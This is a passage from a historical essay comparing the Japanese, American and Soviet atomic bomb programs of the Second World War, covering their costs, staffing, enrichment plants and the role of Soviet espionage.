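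Arakatsu chose centrifuges because he knew that Riken was trying thermal diffusion. Blueprints for turbine-driven machines, including one due for completion in August 1945, survive at Kyoto University, but Nakane says that the centrifuge never got past the design stage. On 21 July 1945 the physicists met naval officers at a hotel on Lake Biwa, where an engineer from the firm Tokyo Keiki explained the design. The Navy told them that it had no uranium ore and that nothing could be done, and F-Go ended at that meeting, five days after the first American test.

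### Staff and money

Staff numbers for both projects are rough. Nakane recalls that a few Riken researchers gave up their own work for Ni-Go, and that he and about ten other young technical officers joined them in March 1944. This suggests perhaps twenty people worked on enrichment, though Nakane put a question mark after the number ten. Most of the laboratory belonged to Ni-Go only on paper. At Kyoto, the known participants in the F-Go meetings include about half a dozen physicists, but that count leaves out students and technicians.

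The museum puts Arakatsu's funding in 1942–43 at less than $80,000, or at most 340,000 yen at the last prewar exchange rate of about 4.3 yen to the dollar. The conversion is only a guide, because the two countries no longer traded, and the figure excludes the later increase in his funding. Yamazaki writes that the Army spent a lot on Ni-Go but gives no total. Even if the two projects together cost ten times the first Kyoto grant, that would be only a fifth of the cost of the German work.

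### Why the projects stayed small

The Army and Navy disliked each other and ran their projects separately for most of the war. The separation probably did less damage than it might seem. Nishina chaired the Navy's committee while he worked for the Army, and he asked Ito for chemicals to make uranium hexafluoride. Riken might have learned about fast neutrons from Kyoto, but that would have been discouraging, because it would have shown that Riken needed more uranium-235, and at a higher purity. Communication between civilian laboratories was also poor, as Kigoshi's year of trouble with fluorine shows.

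Uranium was a more serious obstacle in practice than electricity. Yamazaki estimates that Japan had at most about a ton, which would contain only 7 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with about 50 in the Hiroshima bomb. Nakane claims that Japan had enough for several bombs, but he is unreliable on quantities, since he also recalls an estimate that one bomb would take a ton of nearly pure uranium-235. Nishina warned the Army in July 1943 that production would need a huge plant and enormous amounts of power, but his project never got far enough to need either.

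The scientists also had their own aims. Nishina had built the first cyclotron outside the United States in 1937 and was struggling to finish a much larger one, with advice from Lawrence at Berkeley until the war cut them off. According to the museum's *Yoshio Nishina*, some historians think he used the Army's interest to pay for it. Ni-Go also kept young physicists out of the fighting. Nishina told Kigoshi that uranium research would spare him from going to war, and theorists such as Sin-Itiro Tomonaga joined in name while continuing their own research. Arakatsu said after the war that he would not have accepted the Navy's work if it had not protected young physicists in this way. Historians still disagree about whether Nishina felt the same.

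These motives help explain why nobody seemed in much of a hurry, but they did not decide the outcome. Takeuchi and Kigoshi did try to enrich uranium, but they were short of nickel and ore, and more enthusiasm would not have changed that.

### The Kuroda papers and the claim of a Japanese test

Much of what historians know about Ni-Go comes from notes of Nishina's meetings with Army officers in 1943 and 1944. Kazuo Kuroda, a chemist, took the notes to the United States in 1949, and his widow returned them to Riken in 2002. Guinnessy (2002), in *Atomic Plans Return to Japan*, described the 23 pages as including diagrams of a weak atomic bomb. Rider, Hehl and Injerd (2017), in *The Kuroda Papers*, translated the pages and found that the drawings show only uranium hexafluoride production and the separation column. The translators believe that Japan had a much larger program than most historians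 accept, so they had a strong reason to point out a weapon design if there was one. They also report that Kuroda sometimes altered the pages in front of his students, which is a reason for some caution about the contents.

The Kyoto documents, which Arakatsu's colleague Sakae Shimizu kept, include research reports that confirm how much of F-Go was basic physics.

A few writers claim that Japan exploded an atomic bomb near Hungnam, in what is now North Korea, on 12 August 1945. History News Network names Robert Wilcox as a proponent and the historian Walter Grunden as a critic. The story goes back to a 1946 article in the *Atlanta Constitution*, which relied on one Japanese officer identified by a false name. The museum finds no hard evidence of any atomic bomb research or production in Korea. Robert Furman, who went to Japan after the war to investigate for the Manhattan Project, looked for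 a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge and found nothing close. A bomb would have needed enriched uranium, but three weeks before the supposed test the Navy told its physicists that it did not even have uranium ore.

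## What the United States built and spent, 1942–1945

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.89 billion. More than four-fifths of the money went to two sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the fissile material for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent.

### Where the money went

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks the cost down by site. The figures come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947.

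| Site or item | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total | Part spent on construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oak Ridge, total** | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| Headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories (pilot reactor) | $27 million | 1% | 44% |
| S-50 thermal diffusion plant | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
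| **Hanford** | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| **Uranium, graphite and other materials** | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| **Los Alamos** | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| **Research and development** | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| **Government overhead** | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| **Heavy water plants** | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

About 90 percent of the budget went into producing fissile material, counting Oak Ridge, Hanford, materials and heavy water. Los Alamos cost less than half as much as the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

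Wellerstein thinks secrecy helps explain why people remember the bomb mainly as a feat of physics. Physicists in many countries already knew the basic theory, so the government could publish it in 1945. It kept secret the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants, which had cost far more.

The last column needs some caution because the official history divides costs into "plant" and "operations" without defining either. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-time costs. The entry for research supports this guess, since researchers could hardly have spent 91 percent of their money on buildings alone. K-25 and Hanford were expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Y-12 needed thousands of operators and constant repairs, and operations took more than a third of its budget.

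The average cost per bomb means little because so much of the money bought lasting capacity. A cost study by Brookings, a Washington research institute, counts four bombs or test devices by August 1945, or about $440 million each in dollars of the time. But on 30 July 1945 Groves expected to have about a dozen by the end of the year, which would have brought the average below $160 million.

### The cost in scale

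The Army spent $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945, according to monthly accounts from the same official history, posted in the comments on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). These sums add up to slightly more than the total by site. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944.

American GDP in 1944 was about $220 billion, and Ord puts the total cost of the war to the United States at $296 billion. That averages about $203 million a day over the four years from 1942 to 1945.

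Share of GDP in 1944 = $939 million ÷ $220 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

Share of war spending = $1.89 billion ÷ $296 billion ≈ 0.6 percent

Days of war spending = $1.89 billion ÷ $203 million ≈ 9 days

The United States spent more on small-arms ammunition than on the atomic bomb, and three times as much on tanks. The B-29, the bomber that carried both atomic bombs to Japan, also cost more. Flight Journal puts the cost of designing it and producing 3,970 aircraft at $3 billion, about 1.6 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

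Ord puts the total cost of the bomb up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, which includes $76 million for modifying B-29s and training their crews. The $76 million seems to be a small mistake, because Brookings gives that figure on a page where all such figures are in 1996 dollars. The cost at the time was probably closer to $7 million.

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) includes spending from 1946, which raises the total to $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Stine adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index, which tracks prices across the whole economy. An index based on wages would give a higher figure. On Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each reached 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years, but Apollo lasted much longer and cost more than four times as much in total.

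No one approved the full cost in advance. According to Stine, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about one-fifteenth of the final cost. The plan that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemized about $500 million, about a quarter of the final cost. In February 1944, the leaders of Congress gave War Department officials what amounted to a blank check, without knowing what the money was for.

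### Y-12 and the Treasury's silver

The Army bought about 59,000 acres of farmland near Knoxville, Tennessee, in late 1942, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. Planners expected the town built there, Oak Ridge, to have 13,000 residents, but by September 1945 it had 75,000, many of them in trailers and huts.

The first big plant there, Y-12, used electromagnetic separation. Its basic unit was the calutron, a vacuum tank between the poles of a huge magnet, with a source of charged uranium atoms and a collector for each isotope. Ninety-six tanks made up an oval "racetrack" 122 feet long. Lawrence's group at Berkeley calculated that 2,000 sources and collectors would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, separating the 51 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken about 17 months.

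In January 1943 Groves shocked the contractors by telling them to have the first racetrack running by 1 July. They broke ground on 18 February and settled the design a month later, according to the Department of Energy (2010). By then they had added a second stage of smaller tanks, called Beta, to further enrich the output of the first stage, Alpha.

The magnets needed a lot of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the Army wound the coils with silver borrowed from the US Treasury. The Department of Energy puts the amount at almost 15,000 tons, while Popp and colleagues say more than 12,000.

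In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as he had thought. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12, although none of it was working yet. When the contractors started the first racetrack that fall, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack started in January 1944 and broke down repeatedly, but by the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 percent, which contained only 24 grams of uranium-235.

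Construction at Y-12 employed 20,000 people at its peak, and the contractor interviewed about 400,000 to find them. The plant eventually needed 4,800 tank operators. Many were young women just out of high school in East Tennessee, and each watched two control panels.

Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between November 1943 and September 1945. Popp and colleagues put Oak Ridge's share of the country's electricity at close to 1 percent, which is much more plausible than the figure in the Department of Energy's history. That history states that Oak Ridge as a whole was using one-seventh of all U.S. power by the end of the war. This cannot be right, because the country generated about 270 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a seventh of that is nearly 39 billion, or about 20 times what Y-12 used in almost two years.

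### K-25 and its missing barrier

K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, stood 11 miles from the town. It consisted of fifty four-story buildings joined in a U half a mile long, with 2,892 tanks inside. Each tank held a barrier, the perforated membrane that separated the isotopes. Pumps sent the enriched gas on to the next tank and the rest back to the one before. Builders started the power plant in June 1943 and the main building in September. The power plant became the largest steam-electric plant in the world. The construction force peaked at just over 19,600 workers in April 1944.

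All this time, no one could make a good enough barrier. In late summer 1943, Groves scaled back the plan by dropping the upper part of the cascade, which was the hardest to build, and settling for uranium enriched to about 50 percent, which Y-12 would then finish enriching. In 1944 he ordered a crash program to make so many barriers that enough would pass inspection. By that summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it and wanted Groves to expand Y-12. Engineers fed the first gas into K-25 in January 1945.

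### S-50 and the three plants in series

The method for the third uranium plant came from the Navy, which Roosevelt had told the Army to exclude from the project. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on thermal diffusion for the Navy after the Uranium Committee passed it over in 1940 and Bush and Conant decided in 1942 that it would take too long. In April 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves that Abelson was building a plant in Philadelphia and suggested using its slightly enriched uranium as feed for Y-12.

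Abelson's plant had 100 columns. Groves ordered a 2,142-column plant, S-50, for Oak Ridge and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. Thermal diffusion needs a lot of steam, and the K-25 power plant was almost ready to supply it, while K-25 still lacked its barriers. S-50 cost less than 1 percent of the project's budget.

In the final arrangement S-50 enriched the uranium slightly, K-25 took it further and Y-12 brought it to weapons grade, as Wikipedia's *K-25* describes. This order suited the machines. A calutron could process only so much uranium a day, whatever the mix of isotopes, so its output of uranium-235 depended on how much the feed contained. Natural uranium has 0.72 percent. The product of S-50 had 0.86 percent:

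0.86 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.2

The same tank could therefore collect about a fifth more uranium-235 from S-50's product than from natural uranium, and nearly ten times as much as from natural uranium if K-25 enriched the feed to 7 percent.

The managers had originally chosen the methods as rivals, each meant to produce weapons-grade uranium, and combined them when none could do so fast enough. By mid-August 1945 Oak Ridge had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb. It made another 165 kilograms by the end of the year.

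### Hanford

The plutonium plant was too dangerous to put near Knoxville. Scientists wanted a site of about 225 square miles, with nothing within four miles of the chemical separation buildings. In December 1942 an Army officer and two DuPont engineers toured the West and chose Hanford, on the Columbia River, where cold water for cooling and electricity from two large dams were available.

DuPont first planned to cool the reactors with helium. But Fermi's experiments showed that a reactor had more neutrons to spare than expected, so it could lose some to cooling water and still run. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, worried about corrosion and boiling but trusted the helium design even less, so he chose water in February 1943.

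The design called for 1,200 tons of graphite with aluminum tubes running through it. The tubes held 200 tons of uranium sealed in cans, and pumps forced 75,000 gallons of water a minute past the cans. Each reactor had a nominal power of 250 megawatts, more than a million times the 200 watts that Fermi's reactor in Chicago reached.

The separation plants required an even greater increase in scale, because Glenn Seaborg's chemists had worked with barely visible amounts of plutonium. The Department of Energy puts the increase from laboratory to factory at about a billion times. Workers dissolved the irradiated uranium and added bismuth phosphate, which settled out of the solution and carried the plutonium with it. Seaborg guaranteed only that the process would recover half the plutonium, and Greenewalt accepted it on that basis.

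Plutonium was the only route for which the project built a real pilot plant. DuPont insisted on a small air-cooled reactor and separation plant, known as X-10, at Oak Ridge. According to the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, construction began on 1 February 1943 and the operators took over the reactor area on 16 October.

Hanford's construction camp had 45,000 residents by July 1944. The first reactor started in late September but soon shut down, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The other two reactors started in December 1944 and February 1945. Together the three could make a bomb's worth of plutonium in about 11 days:

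3 × 250 megawatts × 0.75 grams ≈ 560 grams a day

6,300 grams ÷ 560 ≈ 11 days

The four production plants began output soon after ground-breaking, as their main dates show. The end date for Hanford comes from the Manhattan District's construction history (1946).

| Plant | Work began | First results | Size of the construction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | Enriched uranium by February 1944 | 20,000 workers at peak |
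| K-25 | June 1943 | First gas in January 1945 | 19,600 workers at peak |
| S-50 | Mid-1944 | Planned for early 1945 | 90-day contract |
| Hanford | March 1943; finished March 1945 | First plutonium shipped in February 1945 | 45,000 people in the camp |

### Half a million hires

The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, about one in a thousand people in the country. Wellerstein estimates that it had hired about 485,000 people in total by August 1945. He calculated this from the monthly headcounts by assuming that 17 percent of the workforce left and was replaced each month. Some people may have been hired twice, so the number of individuals was probably a little lower.

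Ord calculates that the project used about 220,000 person-years of labor, two-thirds of it in construction. Divided among 485,000 people, that averages less than half a year each.

Turnover was highest among construction workers, at 20 percent a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge, compared with 6.6 percent among operators of the Oak Ridge plants. DuPont hired more than 94,000 people at Hanford to maintain an average workforce of 22,500.

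Three of every four construction workers who left Hanford resigned. When asked why, 26 percent cited illness, 19 percent a move elsewhere, 14 percent another job and 13 percent the working conditions. Only 2 percent complained about wages. Most of the workers the company fired had been absent too often. Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor, said Hanford was "almost like being in prison" and recalled barbed wire, heavy drinking and married couples who had to live apart.

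The Manhattan District blamed turnover partly on the wartime labor market, in which workers could easily find other jobs. Its own sites made turnover worse because they were isolated and short of housing and transport. Security rules also made it hard to explain to workers why they should stay. Contractors could not simply outbid other employers, because the government limited wage increases to control inflation.

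The Army relied on the government's control over labor to staff the bomb project. It was the first organization to get a manpower priority, under which employment offices sent suitable applicants to the project before offering them other jobs. Someone who quit without permission could be barred from other work for 60 days. When the project ran out of electricians, it borrowed them from their employers for 90 days at a time. Officials also made other firms release machinists and toolmakers, even when those firms had urgent war contracts. These powers mattered as much as the budget because the Army could not have found enough skilled workers in 1944 with money alone.

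Scientists were an exception to the pay limits. The District thought many of them asked for too much, but usually paid because it could not do without them. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists nationwide, at most about 2 percent of the people hired.

### Several routes at once

On 5 October 1942, less than three weeks after taking charge, Groves told the scientists in Chicago to choose a reactor design within a week. He said that a wrong decision was better than none, and that because time mattered more than money, they should pursue more than one design if none was clearly the best. For the same reason, Bush had asked that spring for recommendations on every method regardless of cost.

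Under this policy, contractors had to settle their designs before the research was finished, then rebuild parts of the plants when the results came in. Y-12 might have avoided some of its breakdowns if engineers had tested a small version first. Secrecy made such waste easier to accept, because Groves did not have to defend it in public.

The best argument for the policy is how often the experts changed their minds about which method would work:

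- In the fall of 1942 the project's scientific committee considered staking everything on electromagnetic separation, until Conant talked it out of the idea.
- A review led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis then put gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Lawrence's method could ever make enough uranium for a bomb.
- By the summer of 1944 gaseous diffusion looked close to failure, and Lawrence argued that Y-12 was the only way to get a bomb by 1945.
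- Thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over twice, was by then under construction.

If the United States had chosen a single method of enriching uranium in 1942, it probably would not have had a uranium bomb before the war ended. Y-12 was too slow by itself, and K-25, as Groves had built it, could not enrich uranium to weapons grade.

Groves limited both the methods the project pursued and its spending on backups. He dropped the centrifuge in November 1942, after vibration kept breaking the test machines. The heavy water plants, which he built in case graphite failed at Hanford, took only 1 percent of the budget.

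Groves held to the same priority in July 1945. After the first test of a plutonium bomb, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium intended for the Hiroshima bomb to make several implosion bombs instead. Groves refused because redesigning the bombs would have taken time.

### What plutonium alone would have cost

A project that made only plutonium bombs would have been much cheaper. An upper estimate comes from subtracting the three uranium plants and all of Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities from the total, in millions of dollars:

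1,890 − (512 + 478 + 16 + 156) = 728

This is probably too high, because the remainder still includes research on enrichment, materials for the uranium plants and work on the uranium gun. A lower estimate counts only Hanford, the pilot plant and Los Alamos:

390 + 27 + 74 = 491

The lower figure leaves out the uranium and graphite for the reactors and all the early research on plutonium. The true cost of the plutonium work was probably around $600 million. This fits the judgment of Popp and colleagues that the uranium bomb took two-thirds of the project's money and manpower, which would leave about $630 million for plutonium.

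Abandoning the uranium bomb would therefore have saved about $1.3 billion, or a little over six days of war spending. With hindsight, the Army might have had only one fewer bomb by August 1945. Plutonium fueled the test in New Mexico on 16 July and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and Hanford could produce material for new bombs several times as fast as Oak Ridge.

But the plutonium project could have failed at several points. When Groves hired DuPont in 1942, chemists had isolated only a microscopic sample of plutonium and no reactor had ever run. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that a gun-type bomb would not work with reactor-produced plutonium, which left them dependent on implosion. Ord suggests that if they had foreseen this problem earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether. That September, xenon stopped the first Hanford reactor. Until the July 1945 test, no one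 could be sure that implosion would work, and if it had failed, the only usable weapon would have been the uranium bomb.

The money saved would not have removed that danger. Implosion depended on a few experts, and Los Alamos could not have used K-25's budget to hire more. Extra workers might have finished Hanford somewhat earlier, but the bomb still could not have been built without a working design.

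Relying on uranium alone would have been a worse choice. It would have saved perhaps $500 million but left the Army with one bomb in August 1945 and no second until the fall. Military planners had thought since 1942 that winning the war would take more than one bomb.

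## The small Soviet effort, 1942 to August 1945

Soviet leaders knew far more about the American and British programs than the Germans or the Japanese did. They had a summary of the MAUD report by October 1941, within days of Bush telling Roosevelt its conclusions. But they kept their own project at laboratory scale until the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Fission research before the invasion

Most of the leading Soviet nuclear physicists came from Abram Ioffe's Physico-Technical Institute in Leningrad, where Igor Kurchatov led the nuclear work. In 1940 two of his students, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) recount in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that the two physicists repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the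 cause. All three writers work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's wartime laboratory. Their account is patriotic and careless about the American program, but it cites archive documents on the Soviet one.

The theorists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction using Peierls's published formula for critical mass, which was also the basis of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that they calculated about 10 kilograms for a bomb. This was much closer to the true figure than the 600 grams that Frisch and Peierls had calculated. Zeldovich and Khariton had not published their estimate when Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

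In Britain, a similar result reached the government's scientific advisers within weeks. In the Soviet Union, the most direct appeal for a weapon came from Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, and leading scientists in Moscow opposed it. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) was a last, unsuccessful attempt in February 1941 to persuade the government to start military work.

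Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the day the Leningrad institute finished building a large cyclotron. Fission research practically stopped. Part of the institute moved east to Kazan, many of its staff went to the front, and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines.

### Flerov's letter

Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that they contained nothing on fission, which they had covered heavily two years earlier. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Kurchatov, and in April to Stalin, urging him to "build the uranium bomb without delay", according to the biographical article *Georgy Flerov*.

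Szilard had campaigned for this silence to keep German physicists from learning anything useful. Ord points out that the silence was informative to anyone who noticed it, and doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. Flerov's reasoning was sound, but it is not clear that his letter changed anything, because Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence than a gap in the journals.

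### The order of September 1942

John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked for a British minister, had supplied the summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. On 10 October a department head in the NKVD, the Soviet security service, sent its chief, Lavrentiy Beria, a memorandum on the need to organize similar work in the Soviet Union. Beria did nothing with it for months. Holloway says Beria suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross and the other Cambridge spies seemed too good.

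Historians disagree about Beria's part in the decision to start a Soviet project. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with directing atomic espionage from the start of the war and alerting Stalin early in 1942. Holloway traces the decision to information about German work that reached Stalin by a separate route. The dates slightly favor Holloway. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite a memorandum of 6 October 1942 in which Beria recommended a Soviet project to Stalin, but Stalin had signed an order to begin one eight days earlier. If Beria did warn Stalin early in 1942, the warning had no visible effect until the fall.

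Ioffe drafted the order, which Stalin signed on 28 September, during the Battle of Stalingrad. The text survives under a mistaken archive title, *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), although the State Defense Committee was Stalin's war cabinet in Moscow. Stalin told the Academy of Sciences to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Academy was to set up a nuclear laboratory and separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments, using thermal diffusion and a laboratory centrifuge designed by Fritz Lange. The order did not call for a production plant, and the one factory it named, a machinery works in Kazan, was to build Lange's centrifuge.

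Even these tasks fell behind. In February 1943 the Council of People's Commissars (1943) reported to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister in charge, that the thermal diffusion apparatus existed only as a design and that Lange's plans had reached the factory two months late. The laboratory had not received its metals or its two lathes because the Academy had never requested them. In April Kurchatov asked the government, in *Note of I.Kurchatov for M. Pervukhin* (1943), to release one physicist from the army for Lange, who had no assistants.

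### Laboratory No. 2

Molotov later recalled that he had first approached the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who told him the atomic bomb was not a weapon for this war. Molotov then chose Kurchatov, who was 40 and little known. Kurchatov hesitated too, because he doubted a bomb could be ready in time and wanted to do something useful for the front. He became scientific leader of the project in February 1943, and the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow on 12 April.

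The laboratory started with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, six tons of steel, two lathes, ten apartments and 30,000 rubles. On this base Kurchatov planned research on graphite and heavy-water reactors, isotope separation, plutonium chemistry and bomb design. His staff grew slowly:

| Date | Who is counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | First scientists assigned to the laboratory | 11 |
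| 1943 | Scientists (20) and support staff (30) | 50 |
| January 1944 | Everyone at the laboratory | 100 |
| Early 1945 | The whole Soviet project | 1,000 or fewer |

The August figure comes from an order by Ioffe quoted in the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research's *One of Ten Researchers from the First Group of Scientists* (2023). The last figure is Holloway's estimate, which also covers other institutes and so exaggerates the growth in 1944. The Manhattan Project had 125,000 employees in June 1944.

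Evidence on money is thinner. In April 1944 the State Defense Committee gave the laboratory 4 million rubles for the year. At the official rate of 5.3 rubles to the dollar:

4 million ÷ 5.3 ≈ $750,000

The United States spent $939 million on its project in 1944, about 1,250 times the Soviet laboratory's budget at the official exchange rate. The comparison is crude because the official rate was not a market price and the laboratory's budget leaves out what other ministries spent on uranium and graphite. By the same conversion, the laboratory's budget was close to what Germany spent on uranium research in an average year of the war.

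Kurchatov repeatedly asked for more resources. In July 1943 he told Molotov that the country should accumulate 100 tons of uranium by the end of 1945. Nine months later the State Defense Committee ordered production of half a ton of uranium metal. In September 1944 the laboratory got a cyclotron running with equipment that two of its staff had brought from Leningrad, and used the cyclotron to make traces of plutonium.

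That month Kurchatov bypassed Molotov and wrote to Beria. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he said that the foreign effort was on a scale that had "never been seen in the history of world science", while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". He complained most about raw materials and isotope separation, and said that other organizations underestimated the problem and lacked a single leader.

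In December 1944 Stalin moved the project from Molotov to Beria, and work sped up, though it was still laboratory work. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff.

### What the spies supplied

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the fall of 1942, about a year after it began reaching Moscow. He judged that good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. In the spring of 1943 he received summaries of 237 American research papers on isotope separation, reactors and plutonium. By September 1944 he was working through a new batch of about 3,000 pages.

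Two facts that arrived in March 1943 most affected his plans. The Americans and British expected reactors to run on natural uranium, and such reactors would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Ord thinks the source was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British program. Soviet physicists had not thought of the plutonium route. Once they knew what to look for, they found useful details in an article on neptunium that American physicists had published in 1940.

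The first of these facts also exposed a Soviet mistake. In 1940 Soviet physicists had correctly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, but they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. Uranium-238 strongly absorbs neutrons at certain speeds that they pass through as they slow down. In a uniform mixture, neutrons are surrounded by uranium-238 at those speeds, so too many are absorbed. The physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to make every route to a bomb depend on isotope separation.

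The news that other countries were building reactors with natural uranium meant that this reasoning contained an error. The Soviet physicists reexamined the assumption of a uniform mixture and, by Ord's account, almost immediately thought of arranging the uranium in a lattice. If the uranium sits in separate lumps, most neutrons slow down in the moderator between them and meet uranium again only when they are slow enough to split uranium-235. Kurchatov's group only needed to learn from the spies that a solution existed, and could work out the design themselves.

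Ord says Soviet scientists made the same mistake about heavy water. This may go too far, because according to a biography quoted by Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov told a conference in 1940 that ordinary uranium might work with heavy water. But the Soviet Union had hardly any heavy water, so the error about graphite was the one that mattered. Kurchatov later chose graphite for the first plutonium reactors because he expected it to save a year.

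Information about the bomb itself came later. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and reported that plutonium from a reactor splits spontaneously, which rules out a gun-type bomb. Kurchatov's group could not have discovered this because they had no reactor plutonium to measure. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb to a Soviet contact in October 1944, although Ord says the news that implosion might be useful arrived in March 1945. Ord says the most detailed description came from Fuchs in October 1945, after the war.

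Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program about a year, and Ord reports estimates of one to two years. The case for two years rests mainly on early knowledge of plutonium, which Soviet physicists would otherwise have learned about from the American government's report in August 1945. The lower estimate seems more likely. Kurchatov knew from March 1943 that he needed a graphite reactor, but he had far too little uranium to build one, so he couldn't use much of that head start.

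### Why Stalin held back

The demands of the war are enough to explain why the Soviet effort was small in 1941 and 1942. When the MAUD summary arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow. Britain could plan for a weapon that would take two or three years, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of holding their capital until the winter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, add that Soviet experts had assumed until then that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

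Distrust of the intelligence also helps explain the first lost year, but it is a weak explanation after that. In November 1942 Kurchatov told Stalin's government in writing that the foreign work was real. He checked the reports against his own physics, and they led his group to results it could confirm. Suspicion of the spies might still have made Beria cautious about spending large sums, but it can hardly explain why Kurchatov had only half a ton of uranium when he had asked for a hundred tons.

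The war also became a weaker explanation for the project's small size as the Red Army advanced. If the war had been the only obstacle, the project should have grown sharply after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but its leaders asked for 400 people. Kurchatov was already thinking about factories, and his laboratory began developing an industrial plutonium reactor that spring, yet he and Beria still asked Stalin for only a modest expansion.

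Doubt that a bomb was near better explains those last months. The Soviet government had never seen an atomic explosion and would have had to spend enormous sums on the word of physicists and spies, in a country where the war had killed 26 or 27 million people. Stalin had less reason than Roosevelt to take that risk. He was no longer racing Germany and did not expect another major war for 20 or 30 years, so he could wait to see whether the American bomb worked.

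Stalin had some warning of the American bomb. Before the Potsdam conference, agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was roughly four times as powerful as expected. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and three Soviet officials who were there later wrote that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. But he gave no order to do so until after the bombing of Hiroshima, which Holloway believes took him by surprise.

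### The Special Committee

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict creating a Special Committee to build the bomb. Kurchatov had asked Molotov for a special committee in November 1942. Beria chaired the 1945 committee, and Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only scientists among its nine members. Boris Vannikov gave up the munitions ministry to run a new First Main Directorate, which would manage the laboratories, mines and plants.

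Under the edict, published as State Defense Committee (1945), the Special Committee decided how much money, labor and material the directorate needed, and the state planners had to provide it. Less than three years earlier, Kurchatov's laboratory had gone without two lathes because of a missing form. The edict also barred other organizations from interfering with the work or asking about it without permission, and gave the committee ten days to propose which institutes and factories to take over.

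Russia's nuclear industry dates its origin to this edict, according to TASS (2025), rather than to the 1942 order or the founding of Laboratory No. 2. The program's later growth supports that choice. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to build "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the program, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

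## Control of uranium ore and heavy water, 1940–1945

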